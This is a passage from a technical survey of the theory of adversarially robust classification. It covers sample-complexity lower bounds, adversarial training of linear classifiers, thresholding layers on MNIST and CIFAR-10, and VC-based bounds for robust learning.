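Their 2026 algorithm uses a different method and competes with every function whose boundary volume is at most Kr at each radius r. It fits a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate a, where Q(x, 0) is the prediction at x. The values Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r) serve as upper and lower limits for the predictions at all points within distance r of x. Calculating the true limits is NP-hard for general polynomials. The algorithm instead requires, approximately, that Q never change faster in x than it increases in a:

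‖∇ₓQ‖₂ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

If this holds exactly, moving from (x, r) to (y, 0) for a point y within distance r can't increase Q, because what Q gains from the change in x is at most what it loses from the decrease in a. The prediction at y is therefore at most Q(x, r), and the same reasoning shows that it is at least Q(x, −r). The condition is convex, so a standard optimization method can enforce it. (Lange and colleagues credit the language model GPT-5.6 Sol with proposing the extra coordinate.)

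The resulting classifier has a boundary volume of order Kr, and its error is within α of that of the best function in the class. K is a constant for balls, of order √(log m) for intersections of m halfspaces, and of order d^(1/4) for convex sets. The running time is d^(K²/α²) when Kr is at most of order α, again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and can rise to d^(K²/α⁴) for larger radii.

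These results concern computation because the algorithms use far more examples than the problem requires. With d = 10,000 and α = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, learning halfspaces requires about d/α², or one million, examples, while the algorithm uses about d^(1/α²), or 10⁴⁰⁰. It needs so many because its polynomial has about that many coefficients. Standard learning is also hard for known fast methods. Statistical-query algorithms need about d^(1/α²) time for halfspaces even without a robustness requirement, so adding one increases the exponent by at most a logarithmic factor.

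For halfspaces under Gaussian marginals, a learner may not need the correction. Lange and colleagues report that in 2026 Tikhonov and Vasilyan found algorithms that return halfspaces, or combinations of them, in nearly the same time as polynomial regression. A halfspace found this way is automatically robust.

The Gaussian assumption is essential for the broader class. Lange and colleagues point out that on an arbitrary distribution, learning all functions with small boundary volume can require exponentially many samples. Exponentially many inputs can lie so far apart that a robust function may give each of them any label, so the label of one input carries no information about the others.

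The table gives the number of examples needed to reach an error or excess error of α, unless an entry states a fixed error or a running time. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, including those in exponents.

| Setting | Standard learning | Robust learning | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture of Schmidt and colleagues, ℓ∞ budget, 1% error | 1 | ε²√d | Lower bound for every classifier |
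| The same mixture, random perturbations | 1 | 1 | Achieved by averaging |
| Any distribution, compared with the best halfspace (Cullina and colleagues) | d/α² | d/α² | Worst case over distributions |
| Separated classes, no margin left after the attack (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | 1/α | d/α for small α | Published proof for linear classifiers; extends to all classifiers under ℓ∞ |
| Separated classes, margin γ left after the attack (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | ρ²/α | (R/γ)²/α | Upper bounds, achieved by linear classifiers |
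| Gaussian marginals, arbitrary labels, unlimited time | d/α² | d/α², boundary volume of order r | Compared with the best halfspace |
| The same, fast algorithms (Lange and Vasilyan) | time d^(1/α²) | time d^(1/α²), boundary volume of order r + α | Lower bound for statistical-query algorithms |
| Gaussian marginals, boundary volume at most Kr, fast algorithms (Lange and colleagues) | time d^(K²/α²) | the same if Kr is at most of order α | Lower bound for statistical-query algorithms |

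## What adversarial training of linear classifiers achieves as data grow

The lower bounds so far limit every algorithm, and the matching upper bounds come mostly from averaging or from estimators built for a particular mixture. Practitioners usually use adversarial training instead. For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation of a training example lowers its margin by ε‖w‖∗, so the learner minimizes

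(1/n)·Σ ℓ(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖∗),

where the loss ℓ is a decreasing convex function such as the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−t)) or the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t). There is usually no formula for the minimizer. But when n and d are both large, its error is nearly the same for every training set, and one can calculate it.

### From d weights to a few numbers

These calculations use the proportional regime, in which n and d grow together with n/d fixed. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi also fix the distance between the class means in units of the noise, so standard learning already needs a number of examples proportional to d. In the mixture of Schmidt and colleagues, this distance grows like d^(1/4), and one example is enough for standard learning. The exact curves therefore cannot show the √d gap, but they do show how much harder robust learning is when standard learning itself needs on the order of d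 examples.

With round noise, the robust error of a linear classifier depends on its weights only through w·μ, ‖w‖₂ and ‖w‖∗. In the proportional regime, these three numbers converge to fixed values. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found these values with the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, as did Taheri and colleagues at about the same time. The theorem replaces the n × d matrix of random data with two random vectors, one of length n and one of length d. These vectors affect the result only through averages, which become constants as n and d grow. This leaves a minimax problem in a few scalars (eight in the ℓ∞ analysis of Taheri and colleagues). The predictions of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi already match the results of gradient descent almost perfectly in 400 dimensions.

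### One equation for ℓ2 attacks

The simplest case is an ℓ2 budget with Σ = I and training data that some linear classifier separates even after the worst perturbation. Gradient descent then converges to the direction with the largest margin on the training set. Let s be the length of μ, c the cosine of the angle between w and μ, and κ the margin when w has length 1. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove a result equivalent to choosing c so that κ is as large as possible, subject to

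(n/d)·E[(κ − cs + g)₊²] = 1 − c²,

where g is a standard normal variable and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The left side measures how far a typical direction with cosine c falls short of the margin κ on the n examples. The right side measures how much of the shortfall the learner can remove by adjusting the weights perpendicular to μ. Once c is known, the standard error is Q(cs) and the robust error is Q(cs − ε).

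The budget ε does not appear in the equation. For weights of length 1, an ℓ2 attack lowers every training margin by the same amount, so the direction with the largest margin stays the same. As long as ε is below κ, adversarial training returns the same classifier as standard training.

The next table gives solutions to the equation for s = 2 and a test budget of 0.5. The lowest possible standard and robust errors are 2.3% and 6.7%.

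| n/d | Largest separable budget κ | Standard error | Robust error | Robust error of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 8.2% | 18.7% | 12.9% |
| 1 | 1.42 | 7.0% | 16.4% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 1.02 | 6.2% | 14.9% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 7.3% |

With an attack budget of 0.5, the data remain separable up to about six examples per dimension, compared with about 21 without an attack.

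Averaging does better in every row because the maximum-margin classifier depends heavily on the few examples near the boundary. A larger training budget reduces this disadvantage. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that adversarial training lowers the standard error once ε exceeds κ. The term ε‖w‖₂ shrinks the weights, and for small weights the logistic loss is nearly linear, so every example counts about equally. As ε approaches the length of the average of yx, which is about √(s² + d/n), the trained weights approach the direction of that average. With n/d = 1, raising the training budget from 1.42 to just under 2.24 lowers the standard error from 7.0% to 3.7% and the robust error from 16.4% to 9.9%.

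The best training budget can thus be much larger than the actual adversary's. In Taheri and colleagues' calculations for ℓ∞ attacks with the hinge loss, the training budget with the lowest robust error was also usually larger than the test budget, and the difference was greatest when data were scarce.

### Fitting the training data perfectly

A classifier that fits every training example, including mislabeled ones, can still predict well on new inputs, which researchers call benign overfitting. In the ℓ2 case above, this happens when d is much larger than n. The training inputs are then nearly perpendicular to one another, and the maximum-margin direction is close to the average of yx.

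With d = 10,000, n = 100 and s = 4, the equation gives a standard error of 7.0%, compared with 6.9% for averaging. If 10% of the training labels are flipped, the same kind of calculation gives an error of 12.5% on correctly labeled test inputs, compared with 11.1% for averaging. The wrong labels therefore increase the error even when they aren't fitted, and fitting them adds little more.

But a perfect fit to perturbed training data is almost no evidence of robustness on new inputs. When trained on the correct labels, the classifier in this example withstands every attack on its training set up to an ℓ2 budget of about 10.7, but its robust error on new inputs passes one half at a budget of 1.5.

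### Attacks on every coordinate

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from each margin, so the training budget affects the direction of w even when the data are separable. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi plot the standard accuracy for a mean with random coordinates of typical size 1/√d. As the training budget grows, accuracy falls while the data remain separable, rises once they are not, and later falls again. The budget at which this second fall begins depends on n/d.

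The last two stages likely occur because the ℓ1 penalty first removes weights that are mostly sampling noise, and later removes weights on coordinates that carry useful signal. Removing noise matters more when data are scarce. With plenty of data, little noise is left to remove, and a large training budget mainly reduces accuracy. This agrees with the curves of Taheri and colleagues, in which a small training budget lowers the standard error at moderate n/d but raises it when n/d is very large.

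More data reduced both the standard and the robust error in all these calculations. In many models without an adversary, the test error rises near the point where the model can just fit its training data and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Neither group found double descent here for classification, although it occurs in adversarially trained linear regression. Taheri and colleagues found a second sharp drop in error just after the data stop being separable. As n/d grows further, the robust error approaches the best possible value. For ℓ2 attacks, they prove this for every training budget up to the length of μ.

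### When the training budget stops mattering

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) uses methods from statistical physics to derive similar equations for the Gaussian marginal setting with noisy labels. It splits the robust error into the standard error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but an adversary can push across the decision boundary.

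If all coordinates have the same variance and the attack treats them alike, the attack budget used in training hardly matters once data are plentiful. Tanner and colleagues prove that the robust errors from training with and without an adversary then differ by at most a constant times d/n. The true weight vector θ is the only distinguished direction in such data, so both methods converge to θ.

The budget still matters when features differ. Tanner and colleagues simulate two blocks of equally useful features, one more vulnerable to attack than the other, and let the learner choose how strongly to perturb each block during training. Protecting the vulnerable block more lowers the boundary error but raises the standard error, so their sum can rise or fall. Perturbing both blocks equally works well because the same perturbation affects the vulnerable features more.

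The trade-off also depends on which directions the adversary perturbs most. If it mostly perturbs directions unrelated to the labels, a large enough training budget removes the boundary error without reducing accuracy. If it perturbs directions that determine the labels, there is a single best training budget, which the learner has to find by validation.

### Choosing the regularizer

To keep the weights small, learners often add a penalty λR(w) to the training objective, where R is called a regularizer. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) studies which regularizer suits which attack. It again uses Gaussian marginals and compares penalties of the form |w₁|^r + … + |w_d|^r, each with its best λ.

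For large ℓ∞ budgets and scarce data, the ℓ1 penalty (r = 1) gives a lower robust error than r = 2. The ℓ1 norm is the dual of the attack norm, so penalizing it directly limits how far the adversary can lower the margin. This result is consistent with a general upper bound on the difference between training and test error, which contains a term proportional to ε/√n times the largest dual norm that the regularizer allows. For attacks measured in a weighted Euclidean norm, the dual norm was also the best regularizer in the experiments.

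When n/d is very small, part of the ℓ1 penalty's advantage is only that it keeps the classifier from doing worse than guessing. Every classifier then has a standard error near 50%. With r = 1 the boundary error tends to zero, so the robust error is also near 50%. With r = 2 the weights are close to random, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2/√d raises the robust error to about 56%.

Without an attack, r = 2 is the better choice for these data. Vilucchio and colleagues find that, at one example per dimension, the best r falls smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack budget grows, so an intermediate value is best for moderate attacks.

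Adversarial training acts partly as a regularizer. For small budgets, Tanner and colleagues approximate it by standard training with penalties on the weights' norm and its square. But it is not equivalent to an ordinary squared penalty, because the standard error depended on the training budget even when they chose the best λ for each budget.

### When more data make the trained model worse

Chen, Min and colleagues prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) that, for Gaussian and Bernoulli data under ℓ∞ attacks, more data can widen the gap between adversarially trained and standard models on unperturbed inputs. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), Min, Chen and Karbasi argue that more data can also raise the adversarially trained model's own error.

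The effect is easiest to see with the linear loss ℓ(t) = −t, which Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi say Min, Chen and Karbasi used for a mixture with diagonal covariance. This loss has no minimum if the weights are unbounded, so suppose each weight lies between −1 and 1. Let u be the average of yx over the training set. Adversarial training maximizes uⱼwⱼ − ε|wⱼ| for each coordinate j, so it sets wⱼ to the sign of uⱼ if |uⱼ| exceeds ε, and to zero otherwise.

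Suppose every coordinate of μ equals m. If ε is greater than m, a coordinate receives a nonzero weight only if sampling noise pushes its average above ε. More data reduce the noise, so progressively more weights become zero. The next table gives the standard error for d = 10,000, unit noise, m = 0.04 and a training budget of ε = 0.05.

| Examples | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
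| 100 | 10.7% | 8.4% |
| 400 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.003% | 5.6% |
| 40,000 | 0.003% | 27% |

At this budget the adversary can cancel every coordinate of the mean, so no classifier has a robust error below one half. With more data, adversarial training produces a classifier that uses none of the coordinates, which is correct for robust error but loses standard accuracy.

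If ε is below m, enough data eventually give every coordinate its correct weight, and the gap in linear loss between the two models closes. The gap can widen first: with m = 0.04 and ε = 0.03, it grows until about 3,000 examples and then shrinks. If ε is at least m, the gap never shrinks. When some means are well below ε and others barely above it, the loss can fall, rise and fall again as data grow.

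A wider gap in linear loss does not always mean more mistakes, because this loss also falls as margins grow. With ε = 0.03 and 400 examples, the gap is still growing, yet the adversarially trained model mislabels fewer inputs (0.7%) than the standard model (1.1%).

These results are consistent with minimax bounds such as that of Dan and colleagues, which concern the best algorithm for each n. The best achievable error cannot rise with n, because a learner can always discard examples. In the table, a learner that kept only 1,000 of its 40,000 examples would have an error of 0.8% instead of 27%. The minimax bounds also concern robust error, while the table gives standard error. The choice of loss matters too, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi note that results for linear losses can differ greatly from those for the nonlinear losses used in practice.

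### Nearly low-rank data

When there is no adversary and the noise is strong in only a few directions, Buna and colleagues could replace d with a smaller effective dimension. *Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting* (Wang, Wang and Chen, 2026) studies a related case with an ℓ2 adversary, where a few coordinates carry the signal and k others contain only noise with a small standard deviation τ.

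Training uses the ramp loss, which equals 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. The best classifier for the true distribution ignores the k noise coordinates, but a classifier trained on n examples gives them small random weights. In the main example, with one signal coordinate, k = 32, τ = 0.15 and a budget of 0.25, the variance of these weights is about 28 times as large as for the averaging classifier. Wang and colleagues measured a ratio of 26.6 in simulations with 8,192 examples.

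The factor of 28 is the product of two factors of about five. The first arises because only 19% of the examples have margins inside the window, and the others have no influence on small changes in the weights. The second comes from the fixed length of the weight vector. Putting weight on a noise coordinate leaves less for the signal, but it also replaces noise in the signal with the weaker noise of that coordinate, so the loss penalizes that weight less.

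The predicted ratio is 70 without an attack and 14 at a budget of 0.5, so robustness is not the cause of this inefficiency. Widening the window removes most of the inefficiency. At five times the original width, the ramp classifier had slightly less excess robust error than averaging. The ramp loss also does better when the training data are corrupted. After Wang and colleagues shifted 5% of the training inputs far along the noise coordinates, always in the direction of the label, the ramp classifier's excess error was about 0.5% of averaging's.

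Lower noise in the k extra coordinates makes learning easier, though less so under attack. By their formulas, reducing τ from 1 to 0.15 in the main example lowers the excess error of averaging by a factor of about 2,000 without an attack and about 300 with an attack budget of 0.25. Weak noise hardly affects the margin, but the adversary can exploit any weight on a noise coordinate, however small τ is.

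The result compares two algorithms as n grows with the number of coordinates fixed. It does not replace d with a smaller effective dimension, and the excess error still contains a term proportional to k. Wang and colleagues leave the case of growing dimension open and prove no lower bound for other learners.

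## When a nonlinear classifier needs fewer samples

Whether the bounds also limit nonlinear classifiers, such as neural networks, depends on the data. On the Gaussian mixture, a nonlinear classifier gains nothing. On data with binary coordinates, it can remove the extra sample requirement entirely. Photographs are not Gaussian, and none of the theorems so far settles whether the bounds limit neural networks on real images.

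### The same Gaussian data

The lower bounds of Schmidt and colleagues and of Dan and colleagues for the Gaussian mixture also apply to neural networks. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the best robust rule for two classes with the same covariance is linear. Even with limited data, their optimal learner improves on averaging only by choosing better weights, so a curved boundary does not help.

Equal covariance is essential here. If both classes are centred at the origin and one has twice the variance of the other, every linear classifier through the origin has an error of one half, but thresholding the distance from the origin is almost perfect in high dimension.

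### Data with binary coordinates

Schmidt and colleagues also studied what they call the Bernoulli model, a distribution on which nonlinearity makes a large difference. A class vector θ has d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input coordinate xᵢ equals yθᵢ with probability ½ + τ and −yθᵢ with probability ½ − τ, independently of the others. Inputs labelled +1 therefore tend to be slightly closer to θ, and inputs labelled −1 slightly closer to −θ. A smaller τ makes the classes harder to tell apart.

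As in the Gaussian mixture, one example can be enough for standard accuracy. If τ is at least about 1.2·d^(−1/4), the linear classifier with weights yx from a single example (x, y) has a standard error of at most 1% with high probability.

Robustness is much harder for linear classifiers. Suppose that θ is uniformly random, τ is of order d^(−1/4) and the ℓ∞ budget ε is below 3τ. For any γ between 0 and ½, every algorithm that returns a linear classifier has an expected robust error of at least ½ − γ if

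n ≤ c·ε²γ²d / log(d/γ)

for a certain constant c. For a fixed γ, this is order ε²d/log d.

The proof bounds how much the learner can know about each coordinate of θ. One observation of a coordinate shifts the log-odds between θᵢ = +1 and θᵢ = −1 by about 4τ in either direction. Over n examples most of these shifts cancel, so the total is of order τ√n, up to a logarithmic factor. The posterior mean of θᵢ is at most of the same order. A new input multiplied by its label has mean only 2τθᵢ in coordinate i, so the expected margin is at most of order τ²√n·‖w‖₁. The attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁. The margin can stay positive only if τ²√n exceeds ε, which requires n of order ε²/τ⁴, or ε²d.

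This requirement differs from the ε²√d of the Gaussian mixture because the two models use different units. The Gaussian mixture has means of size 1 and noise σ of order d^(1/4), while the Bernoulli model has means of order d^(−1/4) and noise of size 1. Dividing every Gaussian input by σ puts the two on the same scale and turns the budget ε into ε/σ. With this budget, ε²d becomes ε²d/σ², which is of order ε²√d.

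The constants in the proof are very loose. With ε = τ = d^(−1/4) and γ = 0.1, the explicit formula rules out learning from one example only when d exceeds about 350 trillion. Direct calculation shows the effect in far fewer dimensions. When d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate agrees with the class vector 60% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the averaging classifier then needs about eight examples to reduce its robust error to 2%.

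Schmidt and colleagues prove that when ε exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, even if the learner knows θ, so more data cannot bring the error below that level. The bound cannot be as high as one half, because a classifier that uses a single coordinate has a robust error of ½ − τ under any budget below 1.

A nonlinear classifier can avoid all of this by first rounding each coordinate of the input to +1 if it is zero or more and to −1 otherwise. An adversary with a budget ε below 1 can lower a coordinate of 1 only to 1 − ε, which is still positive, and can't raise a coordinate of −1 to zero, so rounding recovers the original input exactly. The robust error of the combined classifier therefore equals the standard error of the linear classifier applied after rounding, and one example is again enough.

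The table gives typical errors for d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1.

| Budget ε | Linear, one example | Linear, weights equal to θ | Rounding, then linear, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002% | practically 0% | 0.002% |
| 0.04 | 50% | practically 0% | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | practically 100% | practically 0% | 0.002% |
| 0.2 | practically 100% | 50% | 0.002% |
| 0.9 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 0.002% |

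Rounding thus removes the need for extra examples when the perturbation budget is small, and it succeeds at larger budgets where these linear classifiers fail even with perfect knowledge of the class vector.

### Why rounding fails on Gaussian inputs

Any step that cleans up the input, followed by a classifier, is itself a classifier. The Gaussian lower bound covers every classifier, so it still applies when such a step is added.

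Rounding works in the Bernoulli model because no clean input has a coordinate strictly between −1 and 1, so an adversary has to cross that gap to change a rounded value. A Gaussian coordinate can take any value, so a slightly shifted coordinate could also have come from a clean input, and many coordinates lie close to any threshold the classifier uses.

Rounding increases the error in the Gaussian worked example with d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 1/4 and every coordinate of μ equal to ±1. After training on one example, about 2% of the coordinates of a new input support the correct label by less than 1/4. The adversary can flip the sign of each of these coordinates, and rounding turns a shift of at most 1/4 into a change of 2. If the learner rounds both the training example and the test inputs, the standard error rises from 0.004% to about 0.6%, and the robust error from 53% to about 92%.

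### A thresholding layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The Bernoulli model resembles MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because most MNIST pixels are almost fully black or white. Schmidt and colleagues therefore tested whether a step similar to rounding reduces the number of examples a neural network needs on MNIST.

They replaced the first layer of a small convolutional network with a fixed layer that computes two numbers from each pixel value x, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

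max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)).

If the adversary raises a black pixel by at most ε, both numbers remain zero. If it lowers a white pixel by at most ε, the first number is still at least 1 − 2ε. The layer therefore removes perturbations of black pixels but only limits the effect of perturbing white ones.

They trained networks with and without this layer on MNIST subsets of different sizes, using both standard and adversarial training. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and then brings it back within the budget. With the thresholding layer, the networks needed significantly fewer examples to reach good robust accuracy. At a budget of 0.1, adding the layer gave nearly the best robustness known in 2018 without any other change to the network or its training.

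The original network could have learned the same filters, and in earlier experiments adversarially trained networks on MNIST did learn them. Adding the layer reduces the number of examples needed because the network no longer has to learn the thresholds from data. Even when a model class contains a good nonlinear rule, learning that rule can take many examples.

The measured robustness may be somewhat too high when the test budget is larger than the threshold. The layer's output is flat below the threshold, so the gradient there is zero, and an attack that follows gradients could miss perturbations that work. When the budget is at most the threshold, no attack can affect the network by perturbing black pixels.

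Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. This agrees with the theory, since pixel values in photographs spread over the whole range and leave no gap in which to place a threshold. But it is weak evidence that photographs behave like the Gaussian mixture, because the experiment tried only one kind of nonlinear step, and a classifier with a different step might make use of other regularities in photographs.

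### Separation between images

The classes in an image data set could also be so close together that no classifier is robust, however much data it is trained on. Bhagoji and colleagues checked this for pairs of classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They applied their optimal-transport bound to 2,000 training images from each class, matching images from opposite classes that an adversary could move to the same point.

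Under the ℓ∞ norm, the classes were so well separated that the resulting lower bounds were of little interest. Under the ℓ2 norm, adversarially trained networks had a higher error than the matching required, so overlap between these images cannot fully explain their errors. The difference grew with the budget, and adversarial training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

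A sample from the Gaussian mixture would pass the same test even though the mixture's classes overlap, so the test doesn't show that real images are easier. In the worked example, two inputs from opposite classes differ by about 6 in a typical coordinate. An adversary could move them to the same point only if they differed by at most 0.5 in every coordinate, which practically never happens. A finite sample can look perfectly separated even when the learner has too few examples to find a robust classifier.

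### When richer data would inherit the Gaussian bound

Schmidt and colleagues argue that a lower bound on simple data matters because more complicated distributions that can "simulate" the Gaussian model inherit its hardness. They don't work out what this requires for images, but the usual way to prove such a claim is a reduction.

Suppose an algorithm learns to classify images robustly from few examples, and a map R turns labeled Gaussian inputs into labeled images without using μ. One could then convert the Gaussian training examples with R, run the algorithm on the resulting images, and classify a new Gaussian input z by applying the learned classifier to R(z). If this procedure were robust with fewer examples than the Gaussian bound allows, it would contradict the bound, so the image algorithm could not exist.

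The argument requires R to have two properties. First, for nearly every μ that the Gaussian prior can produce, the converted examples must follow an image distribution on which the algorithm is supposed to succeed. Second, whenever an adversary shifts z by at most ε in each coordinate, R(z) must change by no more than the image adversary is allowed to change an image. Without the second property, a robust classifier for images might not give a robust classifier for z.

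The Bernoulli model fails the second requirement. Taking the sign of each coordinate turns a Gaussian mixture with means of ±1 and σ = 5 into a Bernoulli model with τ ≈ 0.08. This gives exactly the right distribution, but even a tiny shift in z can flip a sign, which moves a coordinate of R(z) by 2. That is more than any budget below 1 allows. The reduction must fail, because one example is enough for robust learning in the Bernoulli model.

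Copying each Gaussian coordinate into a block of 25 identical pixels satisfies the requirement, because shifting a coordinate by ε shifts every pixel in its block by ε. The bound therefore applies to these images, with d equal to the number of blocks. Using the number of pixels would overstate √d by a factor of five.

The Gaussian mixture could also be only part of a distribution. Suppose 10% of inputs come from the mixture and the other 90% carry no information about μ. A learner then needs about ten times as many examples in total to get the same number from the mixture. If it gets too few from the mixture, its overall robust error is at least about 5%, even if it makes no mistakes on the other inputs.

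Dan and colleagues could construct a reduction between standard and robust classification because both problems were Gaussian, with explicit formulas for the means and covariances. Schmidt and colleagues give no reduction for natural images, and it's hard to see how to construct one. We have no formula for the distribution of natural images, so we couldn't check whether the output of R follows it. The Gaussian bound also averages over random means, so a reduction would need a family of image distributions, one for nearly every μ. A practical recognition task involves only one distribution or a few similar ones, and a learner designed for it can assume that images contain edges and smooth regions. Most distributions in such a family might lack these features.

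Generative models, which turn random numbers into realistic images, are a candidate for the missing map. A 2018 paper by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi assumes that such a model produces the data and derives limits on the robustness of every classifier. Schmidt and colleagues object that good generative models also exist for MNIST, where several defenses against adversarial perturbations have succeeded. Knowing that a generative model exists therefore reveals too little about the details of the data that determine how difficult robustness is. The limits in the 2018 paper also apply with unlimited data, so they would not show that robust learning needs more examples.

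### A property of the linear Gaussian case that failed on CIFAR-10

Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, warns against drawing conclusions about neural networks from the linear Gaussian case. For example, a linear classifier can keep nearly the best possible standard accuracy even when it is adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget many times larger than the class means. At that budget, most of the perturbed training inputs look mislabeled.

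The cause is gradient descent on the linear loss, which changes the weight wⱼ by η(yxⱼ − ε·sign(wⱼ)) at each step, where η is the step size. If every class mean equals μ > 0 and ε is larger than μ, then on average a negative weight rises by η(ε + μ) and a positive one falls by η(ε − μ). The weight hovers around zero, but the upward steps are larger, so it must be positive more often than negative for the steps to balance. It is positive a fraction ½ + μ/(2ε) of the time, which is 83% for ε = 1.5μ and 55% for ε = 10μ.

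With many coordinates, even a slight preference for positive weights can give high accuracy. In 100 dimensions with μ = σ = 1, Hayes measured perfect test accuracy at budgets of 1.5μ, 2μ and 4μ. At 10μ, the average accuracy was between 80% and 90% with the linear and cross-entropy losses. With the hinge loss, it swung between 0% and 100% during training.

This accuracy depends on the fixed step size. Given enough data, the exact minimizer of the adversarial linear loss sets all these weights to zero, as in the earlier analysis. A classifier with zero weights can only guess, but gradient descent with a fixed step never settles at zero, so the signs of the weights still carry information about the classes.

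Hayes then adversarially trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and budgets of 127/255 and 255/255, test accuracy never rose above 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. Even with the smaller budget, an adversary can turn any image an almost uniform grey, which leaves the network nothing to learn from.

The experiment shows that a result for linear classifiers on Gaussian data can fail in other settings, but not why. Hayes changed the data, the model, the number of classes and the step-size schedule together, and tested neither a network on Gaussian data nor a linear classifier on CIFAR-10. The paper's theory also wrongly treats every classifier with positive weights as optimal for the Gaussian problem, which is exactly true only in one dimension. With μ = σ = 1, a classifier that puts almost all its weight on one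 coordinate has an error rate of about 16% in any dimension, while equal weights give practically no errors in 100 dimensions.

*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* studies directed attacks, which target the information that identifies the class. It reports that adversarial training against these attacks lowers robust accuracy when there are few training examples, both in simple models and on real image data sets.

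Hayes's experiments measured only standard accuracy. At budgets of μ or more, no classifier is robust on the Gaussian data anyway. The failure on CIFAR-10 is therefore not evidence about whether the √d requirement applies to networks.

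## Lower bounds proved for neural networks and other nonlinear classes

Several theorems apply directly to neural networks or to arbitrary classes of nonlinear classifiers, but only some of them give a lower bound on the number of examples needed. Others show that a robust network needs many parameters, or that a particular training method finds a fragile network even when a robust one exists. Too few parameters or an unsuitable training method can cause high robust error just as too little data can, but more data would not fix either problem.

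### Classes that a learner must leave

A learning algorithm is called proper if it must return a classifier from the class being learned, and improper if it may return any function. Without an adversary, a proper learner can learn any class of finite VC dimension by picking the classifier with the fewest training mistakes. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that there are classes, even of VC dimension 1, that no proper learner can learn when there is an adversary.

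The construction uses 3m points so far apart that the adversary cannot move two of them to the same place. Every classifier in the class labels all these points +1. For each classifier, the adversary can move m of the points to nearby locations that the classifier labels −1. No two classifiers share such a location, which keeps the VC dimension at 1.

The data are spread evenly over 2m of the points, chosen so that some classifier in the class has all its weak points among the other m. A learner that has seen m examples cannot tell which of the unseen points carry data. A proper learner must return a classifier with m weak points, and on average at least half of them carry data. Its expected robust error is therefore at least 1/4. Montasser and colleagues combine such constructions for every m into one class that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

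An improper learner can label every input +1 in this example and make no robust errors. The theorem therefore limits proper learners and does not show that the data contain too little information. Robey cites it as a case of infinite sample complexity, which is correct only for proper learners. Robey also constructs a class that can be learned from a constant number of examples, as in ordinary learning, if the learner may ignore a small fixed share of the perturbations.

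Montasser and colleagues then give an improper algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension V and every set of perturbations, assuming that some classifier in the class has zero robust error (the realizable case). The algorithm finds classifiers that are robustly correct on subsets of about V training examples. It combines them by boosting, which reweights the data at each step, until their majority vote is correct on every allowed perturbation of every training example. Finally, it reduces the vote to a few of these classifiers.

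A small part of the training set determines this vote, and the vote classifies the remaining examples correctly, so they act as a test set. This gives a sample requirement of order V·V*/α, up to logarithmic factors, where α is the target error and V* is the dual VC dimension, meaning the VC dimension when inputs and classifiers swap roles. For halfspaces V* is proportional to V, but in general it can be almost as large as 2^(V+1), so the bound can be exponential in V.

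The exponential factor came from the method of proof. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound for agnostic learning has no such factor, and they prove that robustness adds at most a constant factor in the realizable case too. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) gives a linear bound for bagging, a simple method that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

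Montasser and colleagues also prove that every learner, proper or not, needs at least order m/α examples to learn robustly, where m is the robust shattering dimension of the class. This dimension is the largest number of pairs of inputs that satisfy two conditions. First, the adversary can move both members of each pair to a common point. Second, for every way of choosing one member from each pair, the class contains a classifier that labels the chosen first members +1 and the chosen second members −1, and keeps those labels under attack.

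This dimension is never larger than V and can be much smaller. For example, the class of all functions has infinite VC dimension, but if the adversary can turn any input into any other, only the two constant classifiers are robust. In the realizable case, one example is enough to choose between them.

These theorems apply to neural network architectures, but their guarantees have little practical use there. The VC dimension of a deep network usually exceeds its number of weights. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the upper bound gives no guarantee, with or without an adversary. The matching lower bound applies to the hardest distribution for the class, and there is no evidence that photographs follow that distribution.

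### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity is an alternative to VC dimension that can depend on the size of a network's weights instead of their number. Give each of the n training examples a random sign σᵢ, equal to +1 or −1, and find the function in the class that agrees best with these signs. The complexity is the average agreement,

(1/n)·E[ max over f of Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ, yᵢ) ].

A class that can match random signs can also match accidental features of the training set. A standard theorem shows that, with high probability, training and test loss differ by at most a constant times the class's complexity, plus a term of order 1/√n, for every function in the class at once.

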